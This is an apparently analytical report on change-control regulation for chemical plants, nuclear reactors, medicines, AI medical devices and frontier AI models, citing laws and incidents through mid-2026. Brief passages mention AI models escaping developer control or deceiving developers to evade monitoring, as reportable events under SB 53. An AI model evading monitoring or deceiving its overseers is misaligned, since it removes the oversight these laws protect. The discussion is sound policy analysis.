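The usual argument is that operators know their own plants best. The people who run the high-pressure pump know that a certain valve sticks in winter, but an inspector reading about the pump learns this only if the company chose to write it down. OSHA's rule uses the operators' knowledge by requiring the team that analyses a process for hazards to include at least one employee with experience of that process.

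An operator that decides on a change itself bears sole responsibility for it. COMAH requires every operator to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and to be able to demonstrate that it has. A manager who has only sent a notice cannot treat the authority's lack of response as independent confirmation of the decision. The worry that regulatory acceptance makes companies complacent therefore applies much less when the operator decides.

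Waiting for approval also prolongs workers' exposure to risk when the change would make a plant safer. HSA's guidance mentions a modification that would cut a worker's yearly risk of death from 5 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. HSA would allow it, but a four-week wait for the answer would expose each worker to an extra risk of death of roughly 1 in 43,000. That is more than twenty times the risk HSA considers broadly acceptable for a whole year. A rule requiring only notice would let the operator make the improvement at once.

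The best argument for notice, though, may be that it lets the regulator decide how inspectors spend their time. Under prior acceptance, companies largely set the regulator's agenda, because inspectors have to read whatever arrives. A well-run site with a large building programme can take up far more of their time than a neglected one that never changes anything. Under a notice rule, the regulator can send inspectors to the neglected site. In Britain, the COMAH Competent Authority must plan routine inspections of every COMAH site, and its *Understanding COMAH* (2022) describes the intervention plans it uses to do this, which it revises each year.

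British regulators had already reached a similar view from experience. *COMAH Competent Authority Strategy for COMAH Regulation 8* (2004), by the HSE inspector Beals, describes the authority's plan to handle revised safety reports with less assessment in the office and more checking on site. Inspectors would examine how each operator managed changes, including how it decided whether a change called for a review of the safety report. Beals also warned that constantly revising safety reports could become bureaucratic without a proportionate gain in safety. Few companies had made the reports part of how they managed safety, and many saw them as a hurdle.

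### The notices that did not come

The same paper contains evidence that weakens the case for notice. Since 1999, operators had been required to inform the authority before making significant modifications. Beals reported that five years later the authority had received far fewer revised safety reports than it expected. Operators said they had been busy with their original reports. Beals thought they had probably been reassessing their risks without updating the documents, and suspected that many did not understand which changes counted.

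The low numbers might also mean that operators had made few significant changes. A regulator cannot tell from the notices alone, because a site with nothing to report looks the same as one that failed to report. A company can also fail to submit a change under prior acceptance, but it is then operating without a required permission, which gives it a stronger reason to ask when in doubt.

British practice may have improved since the rules changed in 2015, but the threshold of a "significant" change is still vague. A Chemical Industries Association article calls the term subjective and suggests treating any increase in risk as significant. The five-yearly review was not always a reliable safeguard either. Stoker (2009), in *COMAH*, criticised operators that left it until the last minute.

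Inspections are supposed to find what operators leave out of their notices. Article 20 of the Seveso directive requires site visits no more than one year apart at upper-tier sites and three years apart at lower-tier ones, unless the authority has a programme based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. A change that an operator wrongly omits might therefore go unseen for a year or more. OSHA's rule sets no interval for government inspections, but it requires employers to audit their own compliance every three years.

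HSA gives an invented example of an inspection working as it should. A fuel terminal doubles the petrol it keeps in a half-empty tank. The operator logs this as not significant, because the number of tanks, and so the chance of a tank failing, has not changed. On a routine visit, an inspector questions the entry, because a tank failure would now spill far more petrol over the containment wall and twice as many petrol tankers would be loading each day. The inspector prohibits storage above the original quantity and makes the operator submit the change for assessment. The operator can easily reverse this change by pumping petrol out, but the site runs with the extra risk until the inspector comes.

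Penalties are the other safeguard, and they vary. Under COMAH, the authority may shut down an installation for failing to submit a required notice on time, which gives a large plant a strong reason to comply. In 2025, OSHA could fine an employer at most $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. An employer can receive several fines at once, and EPA can enforce its own rule separately. Even so, a large petrochemical plant would probably lose more from a day's shutdown than from the fine for a single serious violation.

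### The valves at Geismar

An accident at Geismar, Louisiana, shows what can happen when a company assesses a planned, permanent change badly and does not share the result. The Williams company ran a petrochemical plant there that used a distillation column to separate propylene from propane. Two heat exchangers, called reboilers, heated the column. They fouled in use, and the plant originally had to shut down the column to clean them. In 2001 Williams added valves so that one reboiler could run while the other stood by.

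The relief valve that protected the reboilers from bursting was on the column, so closing the new valves cut the standby reboiler off from it. On 13 June 2013, hot water entered the standby reboiler while liquid propane was trapped inside. The propane heated and expanded until the vessel burst. The explosion and fire killed two workers and injured many more.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but does not issue fines, reported in 2016 that Williams's review of the change had missed the danger of cutting the reboiler off from its relief valve. A later hazard analysis identified the problem and recommended a safeguard, but the company did not implement it effectively. OSHA's rule had required both the review and the periodic hazard analysis, but it did not require anyone outside the company to see either. The valves stayed in service for twelve years.

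Defenders of record-keeping can reply that Williams failed to do properly what the law already required, so the remedy is to enforce the rule. They can also doubt that prior acceptance would have helped. Williams had not noticed the hazard and saw the valves as a modest improvement that made cleaning easier, so it would probably have judged the change immaterial and never submitted it. Even if Williams had submitted it, the inspector would have read a description written by people who believed the reboiler was protected.

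This reply is convincing about the original review but less so about what happened afterwards. By the time of the later analysis, someone at Williams had recognised and recorded the danger. A regulator that received the analysis would only have needed to ask whether the company had fixed the problem. An inspector with access to the records could have asked the same question, but would first have had to visit the plant and find that recommendation in years of paperwork.

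## The case for sorting changes by risk: nuclear plants, medicines and medical devices

At Geismar, a change meant to make cleaning easier created a fatal hazard. But most changes at a plant like that are minor, and a regulator that had to accept every one would spend much of its time on new gaskets and reworded checklists. The obvious compromise is to require prior acceptance only for changes that could do serious harm, but then somebody has to identify those changes before the regulator has looked at any of them.

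American law sorts changes by risk differently for nuclear plants, medicines and medical devices. A reactor operator tests each change against eight criteria, while a drug company matches its change to one of four filing categories. The maker of an AI medical device can ask the regulator to approve a plan for future changes and, once the plan is approved, make those changes without applying again.

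### What a reactor operator may change alone

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Each operator has a *final safety analysis report*, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case. It describes the plant and contains the calculations showing that the plant could cope with a set of accidents. The licence contains *technical specifications*, binding limits on how the operator runs the plant, such as how long a safety pump may be out of service.

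An operator always needs a licence amendment, the NRC's form of prior acceptance, to change a technical specification. Most other changes come under 10 CFR 50.59, a federal nuclear regulation that dates from 1962. It lets the operator go ahead without approval unless the change meets any of eight criteria.

The operator first *screens* the proposed alteration. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an alteration counts as a change only if it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or the calculations showing that the function will work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), adds that a full evaluation is needed unless the operator can conclude that there is no adverse effect.

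Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps that send cooling water to the core if a pipe breaks. Both are wearing out, and the operator wants to replace them. If the new pumps are equivalent to the old ones, the process ends at screening. But the operator cannot skip the analysis just because its report doesn't mention the part. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which explains the reasoning behind the current rule, gives the example of a pump's bearings. Even if the report doesn't describe the bearings, it describes what the pump has to do, so the operator must check whether new bearings would affect that.

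Now suppose the manufacturer has stopped making the old model, and the new one takes 22 seconds to reach full flow instead of 20. Reduced performance is an adverse effect, so the operator has to work through all eight criteria. If the change meets any of them, the operator needs a licence amendment.

| Would the change do any of these? | The slower pumps |
|---|---|
| Make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent | No. The pumps start only after a pipe has broken. |
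| Make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | No. The pumps meet the same standards, and the emergency generators can power them. |
| More than minimally increase the radiation dose from an accident in the report | No. The calculations already allow 30 seconds to reach full flow. |
| More than minimally increase the dose from an equipment malfunction in the report | No. If one pump fails, the other still delivers enough water. |
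| Make a new type of accident possible | No. |
| Make possible a malfunction of safety equipment with a new result | No. A failed pump delivers no water, as before. |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel | No. The cladding stays within its existing temperature limit. |
| Depart from the report's method of calculation | No. The engineers used the same method. |

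The operator can install the pumps, but it must record the reasons for its conclusion and keep that record until the licence ends. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of each change it made this way, with a summary of the evaluation. The NRC might therefore first hear of the pumps two years after the operator installed them.

A small difference in design could reverse the answer. Suppose both new pumps have digital controllers that run the same software. The old calculations assumed that one pump might fail while the other kept going, but a software fault could stop both at once. That would be a malfunction with a new result, so the operator would need an amendment. With some modifications, an operator can install and test equipment while waiting for permission to use it, though it risks wasting its money if the NRC refuses. It could hardly do that here, because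 the reactor needs working emergency pumps.

The operator also could not argue that the new pumps' reliability makes up for the software problem. The NRC's inspectors treat each criterion separately, so a lower dose cannot offset a higher likelihood of malfunction.

### Why "more than minimal"

Before the 1999 revision, the threshold was much lower. An operator needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased", however slightly. The rule called such a change an "unreviewed safety question".

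That term caused confusion because it sounded like a judgment on whether the change was safe. A staff paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) explained that the rule determines only when the NRC has to approve a change, not whether the change is safe. A change that needs approval may turn out to be harmless. The 1999 revision dropped the term and listed the criteria for needing an amendment.

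The revision also replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase". According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a strict reading of the old wording had placed a significant burden on the industry "with no clear safety benefits". When it licensed the plants, it had sorted accidents into broad frequency classes, such as those likely to happen once in a plant's life, and set its dose limits cautiously, so a minimal increase would not have affected the decision to license. Operators welcomed the change, and utilities with power reactors sent 35 of the 60 comments on the proposal.

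A second staff paper, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999), records the instruction that "minimal" should mean more than negligible. It also had to mean well below "significant", because the NRC must complete any hearing before it grants an amendment that involves a significant increase in risk. The revision set no numerical threshold for the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions, so operators can rely on engineering judgement.

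The new wording also changed what an operator must do when it is unsure whether a change increases risk. Previously, an operator that could not rule out an increase had to apply. Now, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, it has to apply only if there is some reason to conclude that the likelihood of a malfunction has increased. Doubt at the screening stage leads to a full evaluation, but an operator that still cannot tell after the evaluation whether the risk has gone up may go ahead. This seems reasonable for a familiar type of valve with decades of operating data. It is a weaker safeguard for new technology, where there may be no sign of an increase because nobody has used the equipment for long.

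### A tenth of the remaining margin

The NRC did give numbers for radiation doses. The legal limit on the thyroid dose to someone at the edge of the site after an accident is 300 rem. For fuel-handling accidents, a guideline sets a lower figure of 75 rem. An operator may raise the calculated dose by up to a tenth of the gap between its current value and the legal limit, provided the result stays within the guideline.

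In one of the NRC's examples, a change raises the dose from 50 rem to 70. The original dose is 250 rem below the limit, and the operator may add up to a tenth of that gap, or 25 rem, without approval. The change is therefore allowed. In another example, a change raises the dose from 25 rem to 65. The operator may add only 27.5 rem, so this change needs approval, even though the final dose is lower than in the first example.

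The rule therefore restricts the size of each increase more tightly than the resulting dose. The second operator could reach 65 rem without approval by making two separate changes, first raising the dose from 25 to 50 and later from 50 to 65. But the allowance shrinks as the dose approaches the limit. If the calculated dose to control room staff is 4 rem and the limit is 5, the operator can add only 0.1 without approval.

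An operator could also try to make a later modification fit within its calculated results by first adopting a more favourable method of calculation and updating its report. The eighth criterion is meant to prevent this. A new method needs approval unless the NRC has already approved it for that purpose, and an adjustment to the existing method needs approval unless the results are conservative or essentially the same.

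### Sorting by calculated risk

The eight criteria suit plants whose safety reports analyse a fixed list of accidents. Designers of newer reactors rely more on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each possible sequence of failures would occur and how much harm it would do. In June 2026, the NRC endorsed an industry method as an alternative to the eight criteria for certain new designs, because the criteria "may not readily apply" to them (Federal Register, 2026). An operator still has to request an exemption before using the method.

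The NRC had gone further in March with Part 53, a new licensing route announced in its *NRC Unveils First New Reactor Licensing Process in Decades* (2026). Part 53 has its own criteria for which changes need approval, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports*. An operator needs approval for a change that would, for example, make a sequence of failures "risk significant" for the first time, push the plant's total calculated risk past its target, or more than minimally weaken *defence in depth*, the use of several independent layers of protection. A change that raises the calculated risk but meets none of the criteria can go ahead without approval. The operator keeps the same records as under the older rule and reports at least every 24 months.

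Part 53 treats changes to a plant's management differently from changes to its hardware. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* requires an operator to get an amendment to make its emergency plan less effective. Any other change to the plan needs only an analysis and a report within 30 days after it takes effect. An operator that wants to reduce its commitments on quality assurance, its system for checking its own work, has to ask the NRC. If the NRC doesn't answer within 60 days, the operator can treat the request as accepted, which is a form of deemed consent.

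The NRC is also reconsidering the older rule, section 50.59. In 1999 it declined to base decisions under the rule on probabilistic risk assessment, because that would have required more fundamental changes to the rule. In July 2026 it proposed such changes. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, operators could use the estimated frequency of core damage, along with other measures, to show that an increase is minimal. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that they could also adopt some new methods of calculation without approval if they have an acceptable programme for testing such methods. The NRC would then review how a company tests its methods instead of reviewing each one.

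The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), slides from a public meeting in August, gave December 2026 as the estimated date for the final rule. The agency was still asking whether the proposal would work for plants with digital systems. That question is hard to answer for cases like the two pumps with the same software, because engineers have far less data on how often identical programs fail together than on how often pumps wear out.

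### Four ways to change a medicine

A company that sells a medicine in the United States sorts its manufacturing changes by their potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. For a sterile injection sold in glass vials, changing the sterilisation method has substantial potential for harm, so the company may not ship the altered product until FDA approves the change. A new vial seal that does not affect the drug's quality is a moderate change, so the 30-day wait applies.

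If the company adds a purity test, it can start shipping as soon as FDA receives the filing. If it replaces a mixing tank with another of the same design, it makes the change and describes it in the next annual report.

A company must assess the effects of a manufacturing change before it ships the product, whichever category the change falls into. FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004) introduced this requirement to implement a 1997 law.

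The sorting depends on whether a change tightens or loosens controls, as well as on its size. The company can add a test immediately. It can drop one after a 30-day wait if it does so to match an official compendium, a published set of drug standards. Other changes that loosen the approved specification generally need full approval. Unlike a blanket waiting period, this approach answers much of the objection that prior acceptance delays safety improvements.

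A drug company also has less to interpret than a reactor operator, because the drug regulation in the eCFR gives examples for each category of change, some as specific as a changed imprint on a tablet.

Under the rules for medicines, a company can also ask FDA to approve a *protocol*, which sets out the tests that a certain type of manufacturing change must pass. After approving the protocol, FDA may let the company use a less demanding category for changes of that type. For example, a company with an approved protocol for testing shelf life can extend the expiry date when it has the full data and mention this in its annual report, without FDA approving each result.

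### A plan for changing AI devices

FDA takes this idea further for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer may want to retrain its software several times a year, and a new application each time would be slow. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final version, August 2025) explains how the manufacturer can avoid this by including a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to sell the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without applying again.

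*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), describes the plan's three parts. One is the *description of modifications*, which lists the changes the company expects to make. Each change must be specific and limited, and the company must be able to verify it. The description also covers how often updates may occur, whether they are automatic, and whether they go to every device or adapt the software to one hospital or patient.

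The *modification protocol* explains how the company will make and test each change. It covers the training and test data, the parts of the model that retraining may alter, and the results a new version must achieve. The test data should come from several sites, and the company must keep them separate from the training data. The protocol also sets out how the company will monitor an update in use and when it will go back to the previous version.

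In the *impact assessment*, the company analyses the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk that the device will work less well for some groups of patients. It has to consider the changes both individually and together, because updates that are harmless on their own may cause harm in combination.

Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. One of FDA's examples is a tool that examines photographs of skin lesions. Its maker could use a plan to add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not to add thermal imaging or to turn a tool for doctors into one for patients. Most changes to the plan itself also require a new submission. If a company departs from its plan, the device may count as "adulterated" or "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell.

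FDA also limits how far one product's updates can influence the approval of the next. Many devices reach the American market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan for updates, the manufacturer compares the new device with the version before any of those updates. It can use a later version only if FDA has cleared that version separately.

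### A retrained alarm

Suppose a hospital monitor uses AI to warn nurses that a patient may soon deteriorate, and nurses complain of too many false alarms. The company has an authorised plan that lets it retrain the model to reduce false alarms. It tests each new version on records from 4,000 patients, 400 of whom deteriorated. The current version catches 368 of those 400 (92%) and gives false alarms for 540 of the other 3,600 (15%).

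Under the plan, a new version must catch at least 90% of the patients who deteriorated, and at least 85% in every age group. It may give false alarms for no more than 12% of the others. The first retrained version passes, catching 364 patients, or 91%, and at least 87% in every age group. Its false alarms fall to 396, or 11%. The company records the results, updates the labelling to explain what has changed, and releases the new version.

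That version misses 36 deteriorating patients in the test, up from 32. FDA accepted the possibility of such a trade-off when it authorised the 90% threshold. But the threshold is fixed, so the company cannot keep lowering the detection rate a little with each update. This is stricter than the NRC's rule on doses, under which the operator measures each new increase from the latest figure.

The next version gives far fewer false alarms (8%) but catches only 352 patients (88%). It fails, so the company cannot release it under the plan. The company can retrain the model, or submit a new application arguing that nurses respond faster when they trust the alarm. That may well be true, but FDA would have to decide whether it justifies missing more patients.

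Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. In a test with 400 deteriorating patients, a version that really catches only 88% of them has about a one in eight chance of reaching the 90% pass mark. If the company trained five versions of that quality and tested each on fresh patients, there would be nearly an even chance that at least one would pass. The plan could limit the number of attempts or set the pass mark high enough to allow for luck. FDA expects the protocol to include a statistical plan, so its reviewers could spot this problem, but they would have to do so before the company has trained any of the new versions.

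### What the regulator gains

The main argument for sorting changes by risk is that reviewers have limited time and find more problems when they spend longer on fewer changes. Suppose, for illustration, that companies make 500 changes a year, ten of them dangerous, and the regulator has 1,000 hours to review them. If every change needs its acceptance, the regulator can spend two hours on each and might catch two of the ten dangerous ones.

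Now suppose the companies submit only the 50 changes that look risky, and these include eight of the ten dangerous ones. The regulator can spend 20 hours on each. If it catches three-quarters of the dangerous changes it sees, it stops six. With these figures, sorting does better than reviewing everything as long as the companies submit at least three of the ten dangerous changes. The companies therefore don't have to sort very well, provided the longer reviews are much better than the short ones.

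The case for sorting is stronger still if many of the changes regulators review have little effect on safety. At the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, the builders of two new reactors needed approval to alter anything in the most tightly controlled part of the design description. Power Magazine reports that the NRC now thinks some of those requests "may not have been important to safety", and that it found some applicants had put more into that part of the description than they needed to. A company can therefore sort too strictly as well as too loosely, and sorting too strictly takes up review time the regulator could have spent on something else.

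A plan approved in advance also lets the company and FDA agree on the pass mark for an update before the update exists, when neither knows which versions will pass. It is much easier to agree on a sensible threshold at that stage than after a promising version has just missed it, when the company has already spent the money and wants approval.

### The firm does the sorting

In that invented example, the companies failed to submit two of the ten dangerous changes. That might be acceptable if the two were random, but a company is most likely to leave out the dangers it has not noticed and so has done nothing to control. The valves at Geismar would probably not have been reviewed, because the mistake that made them unsafe also made them look minor.

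The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection guidance describes how an operator could misjudge whether a change matters by searching the plant's safety report for the name of the part. This can miss indirect effects, such as heat from a new pump damaging nearby electronics.

The company also has a reason to conclude that a reactor change needs no amendment, because it can then start work without preparing an application and waiting for a decision. Few engineers would falsify an evaluation to avoid that delay, but the criteria leave much to judgement, and it is easy to interpret "minimal" too broadly when an expensive shutdown is already scheduled.

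In 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recognised that Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, had been refuelled in ways that its safety analysis did not cover, and it began a review of section 50.59 as a result. The revised rule has clearer criteria for which changes need prior approval, but the operator still applies them. The owner of the San Onofre plant in California did so when it replaced the plant's steam generators, and its decision became notorious after one of the new generators leaked.

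Defenders of self-screening can point out that the company has to leave evidence of its reasoning. Every reactor change that goes through a full evaluation and proceeds without a licence amendment has a written justification, and the NRC has a specific procedure for inspecting these justifications. An operator that knows an inspector may read its reasoning has some incentive to be careful. The earlier screening stage is weaker, because a change that the operator screens out is never evaluated under the eight criteria. To find mistakes there, an inspector has to look through the changes that the operator considered too trivial to analyse.

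The medicines system offers a partial remedy for moderate changes, because FDA can check the company's classification during the 30-day wait. This takes far less work than a full review, since an official needs to understand what the change is and what it could affect, but does not have to decide whether it is safe. Minor changes get no such check until the annual report.

### Changes nobody planned

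A predetermined plan avoids some of these problems because the regulator has a say in the sorting. However, it covers only changes that the company could describe in advance. If a hospital discovers that the alarm performs badly for patients on a new drug, and the fix is not in the plan, the company will usually need to make a new submission, and patients may have to wait for the improvement.

Sending unexpected changes to the regulator is safer than letting them through, so it is the right default. But it encourages companies to write broad plans. A plan to "improve performance" would cover almost any change, so FDA would learn little from it. If FDA insists on narrow descriptions, the plans will be easier to assess, but companies will have to file more applications. The EU faces the same choice because its AI Act exempts certain changes to high-risk systems if the provider planned and documented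 them from the start.

A planned change can also have unexpected effects. If the company retrains the alarm to reduce false warnings, the new version might pass every test but respond 20 minutes later than before. The protocol must check that other aspects of performance have not got worse, but this would catch the delay only if response time were on the list of things to check. Small approved changes can also accumulate, as they have with pacemakers and other heart devices, which makers often alter many times under one original approval.

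A medical device's intended use limits these problems. The alarm has one job, and the company can list most of the ways it might do that job badly. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable limit. Its developer may retrain it to write better code and find that it has also become better at breaking into computer systems. The new version would still pass under a plan that measured only code quality.

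Changes to a model's safeguards are a much better fit. When Anthropic set out to reduce the number of harmless requests that Fable 5's filters caught, it faced a problem similar to the hospital alarm's. A plan for that work could set the minimum share of dangerous requests that the filter must still stop, measured on test questions that the engineers adjusting it had never seen, and allow any adjustment that met this standard. The test questions would need to be replaced regularly because people trying to get past a filter, unlike patients, change their methods.

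## What AI developers must now tell governments when they release or change a model

A developer can release a frontier model in the United States or the European Union without first asking a regulator to accept it. The laws written for these models mostly require the developer to publish information by the day of release and to report certain events afterwards. These legal requirements are lighter than those for the operator of a British gas platform. But the US government has also intervened without relying on a law about AI releases. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic's newest models offline within hours, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request.

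### California: publish by the day of release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how capable they are. The total includes the original training run and any later training.

A developer must publish a *transparency report* on its website before or when it makes a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, available to others. The basic report is short and covers such things as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise how they assessed the model for catastrophic risk, what they found and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or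 do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

California's requirement is looser than the advance notice that operators of Seveso sites must give, because state officials may learn about a new model at the same time as its first customers. But the developer's report is public, so rival companies and academics can check it for mistakes, whereas hardly anyone outside an American chemical plant sees its change records.

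Large developers must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally directly to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. Suppose a company that reports every three months sends a summary on 1 January, starts using a new model internally on 10 January and releases it six weeks later. Its next summary is not due until April, so the state might not learn about the risks of internal use until after the model's release.

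### The company writes its own test

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and explain there how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer therefore both writes and applies the criteria, whereas a nuclear plant operator screens its own changes against eight criteria that the regulator wrote.

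Whether an ordinary update requires a new report can depend heavily on the criteria used. If training a model to write better code also makes it better at hacking, a framework based on measured capabilities would probably require a new report. A framework based only on the amount of extra training might not, because a fairly short training run can produce a large change in one skill.

It is even less certain whether a change to safeguards requires a new transparency report. A developer could loosen the filter that blocks dangerous requests without altering the model's weights, then argue that it has not modified the model, even though customers can now do things with it that they could not do before. The act requires the transparency report to describe general restrictions on use, but it does not separately require a new report when those restrictions change.

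The main check on a large developer is that it must follow its own framework. If it doesn't, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and far less for the largest developers. The act gives the state no power to delay or withdraw a model.

A company that makes a "material modification" to the framework itself has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so this is a notify-after rule. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define this term either. Read literally, the act would let a company raise its threshold for a substantial modification, release an updated model without a new report, and publish the new threshold a few weeks later. No official could stop this, though it would be embarrassing for the company,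 which would have to justify the change publicly and could not make materially false statements about it.

### Reporting incidents

California's deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

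The definition leaves out some events that most people would consider serious. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company could lose its most capable model to a foreign intelligence service and, as long as nobody had yet been harmed, probably have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state. However, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

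### New York and Illinois: similar rules, shorter deadlines

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and the revisions she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws have nearly identical rules on transparency reports and frameworks, and both let each company define a substantial modification.

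The deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the revisions, requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. A company therefore cannot delay its report by prolonging its internal investigation, as it perhaps could in California, where the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident.

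New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current *disclosure statement* with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paid their share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act sets no safety test for accepting the statement, which lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

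The new office may matter more for its power to make rules. Without waiting for a new law, it can consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks directly. That power would let New York demand earlier or fuller notice, but nothing in it suggests that the office could require approval. Penalties for breaking the main rules reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

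Illinois adopted a similar law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in 2026. It has the same 72-hour deadline and maximum penalties, but developers must renew its disclosure statement every year rather than every two. Its main addition is that, from 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor may see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the company. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

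The audit makes Illinois's law stricter than one that only requires companies to keep records, because someone outside the company will read them. However, the auditor arrives after the models are in use, and checks whether the company followed its procedures rather than whether its models are safe. At Geismar, such an auditor might have noticed that the company had not properly acted on its own hazard analysis, but would have missed the danger if they had only confirmed that the company had reviewed the new valves.

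The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework and the audits both begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* also dates the transparency reports to 2028, although the act's section on them gives no date. The difference may have little practical effect, because a developer that publishes a report for California can use much the same document in Illinois.

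### Europe: a report to the regulator and a power to withdraw

The European Union comes closer to the Seveso approach. Its AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 training operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can therefore learn of a powerful model while the company is still training it.

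In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for AI developers. Companies that sign it agree to give the Commission's AI Office a *model report* by the time they put a model on the European market. The report describes the model and explains why the company considers the model's most serious risks acceptable.

The code's test for a later change is close to HSE's offshore test of whether the grounds for acceptance still hold. A company that has signed the code must update its model report if it has reason to believe its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training has made the model materially more capable. But the justification is the company's own, and the AI Office does not have to agree with it. When the company makes such a change deliberately, it must redo the risk assessment and finish the update before offering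 the changed model. It then has five business days to send the update to the office, which may therefore read it after customers have started using the new version.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As at a Seveso site, the company can proceed unless the authority finds a problem and acts on it.

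The Act has separate rules for *high-risk systems*, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in that assessment do not count.

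The exemption resembles FDA's predetermined change control plan for medical devices. But FDA reviews and authorises that plan, whereas most providers of the high-risk uses listed in the Act carry out the assessment themselves. A provider could describe its future changes quite broadly without any official having to agree that the description was specific enough. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to delay them until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

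### Washington: 30 days, if the developer agrees

The US federal government has no equivalent statute. President Trump set out its policy on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, a developer could give the government access to a *covered frontier model* for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could help the government choose those partners. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

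The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be before the public release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of how well they can carry out cyber operations. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently not be covered.

The order expressly states that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. In the terms used for other industries, the section provides for advance notice with a waiting period, but notice is voluntary and the order does not require the developer to wait for a favourable result.

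The disclaimer limits only what the agencies can do under that section of the order. Another section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21pm that Friday, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an export control directive barring every foreign national from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

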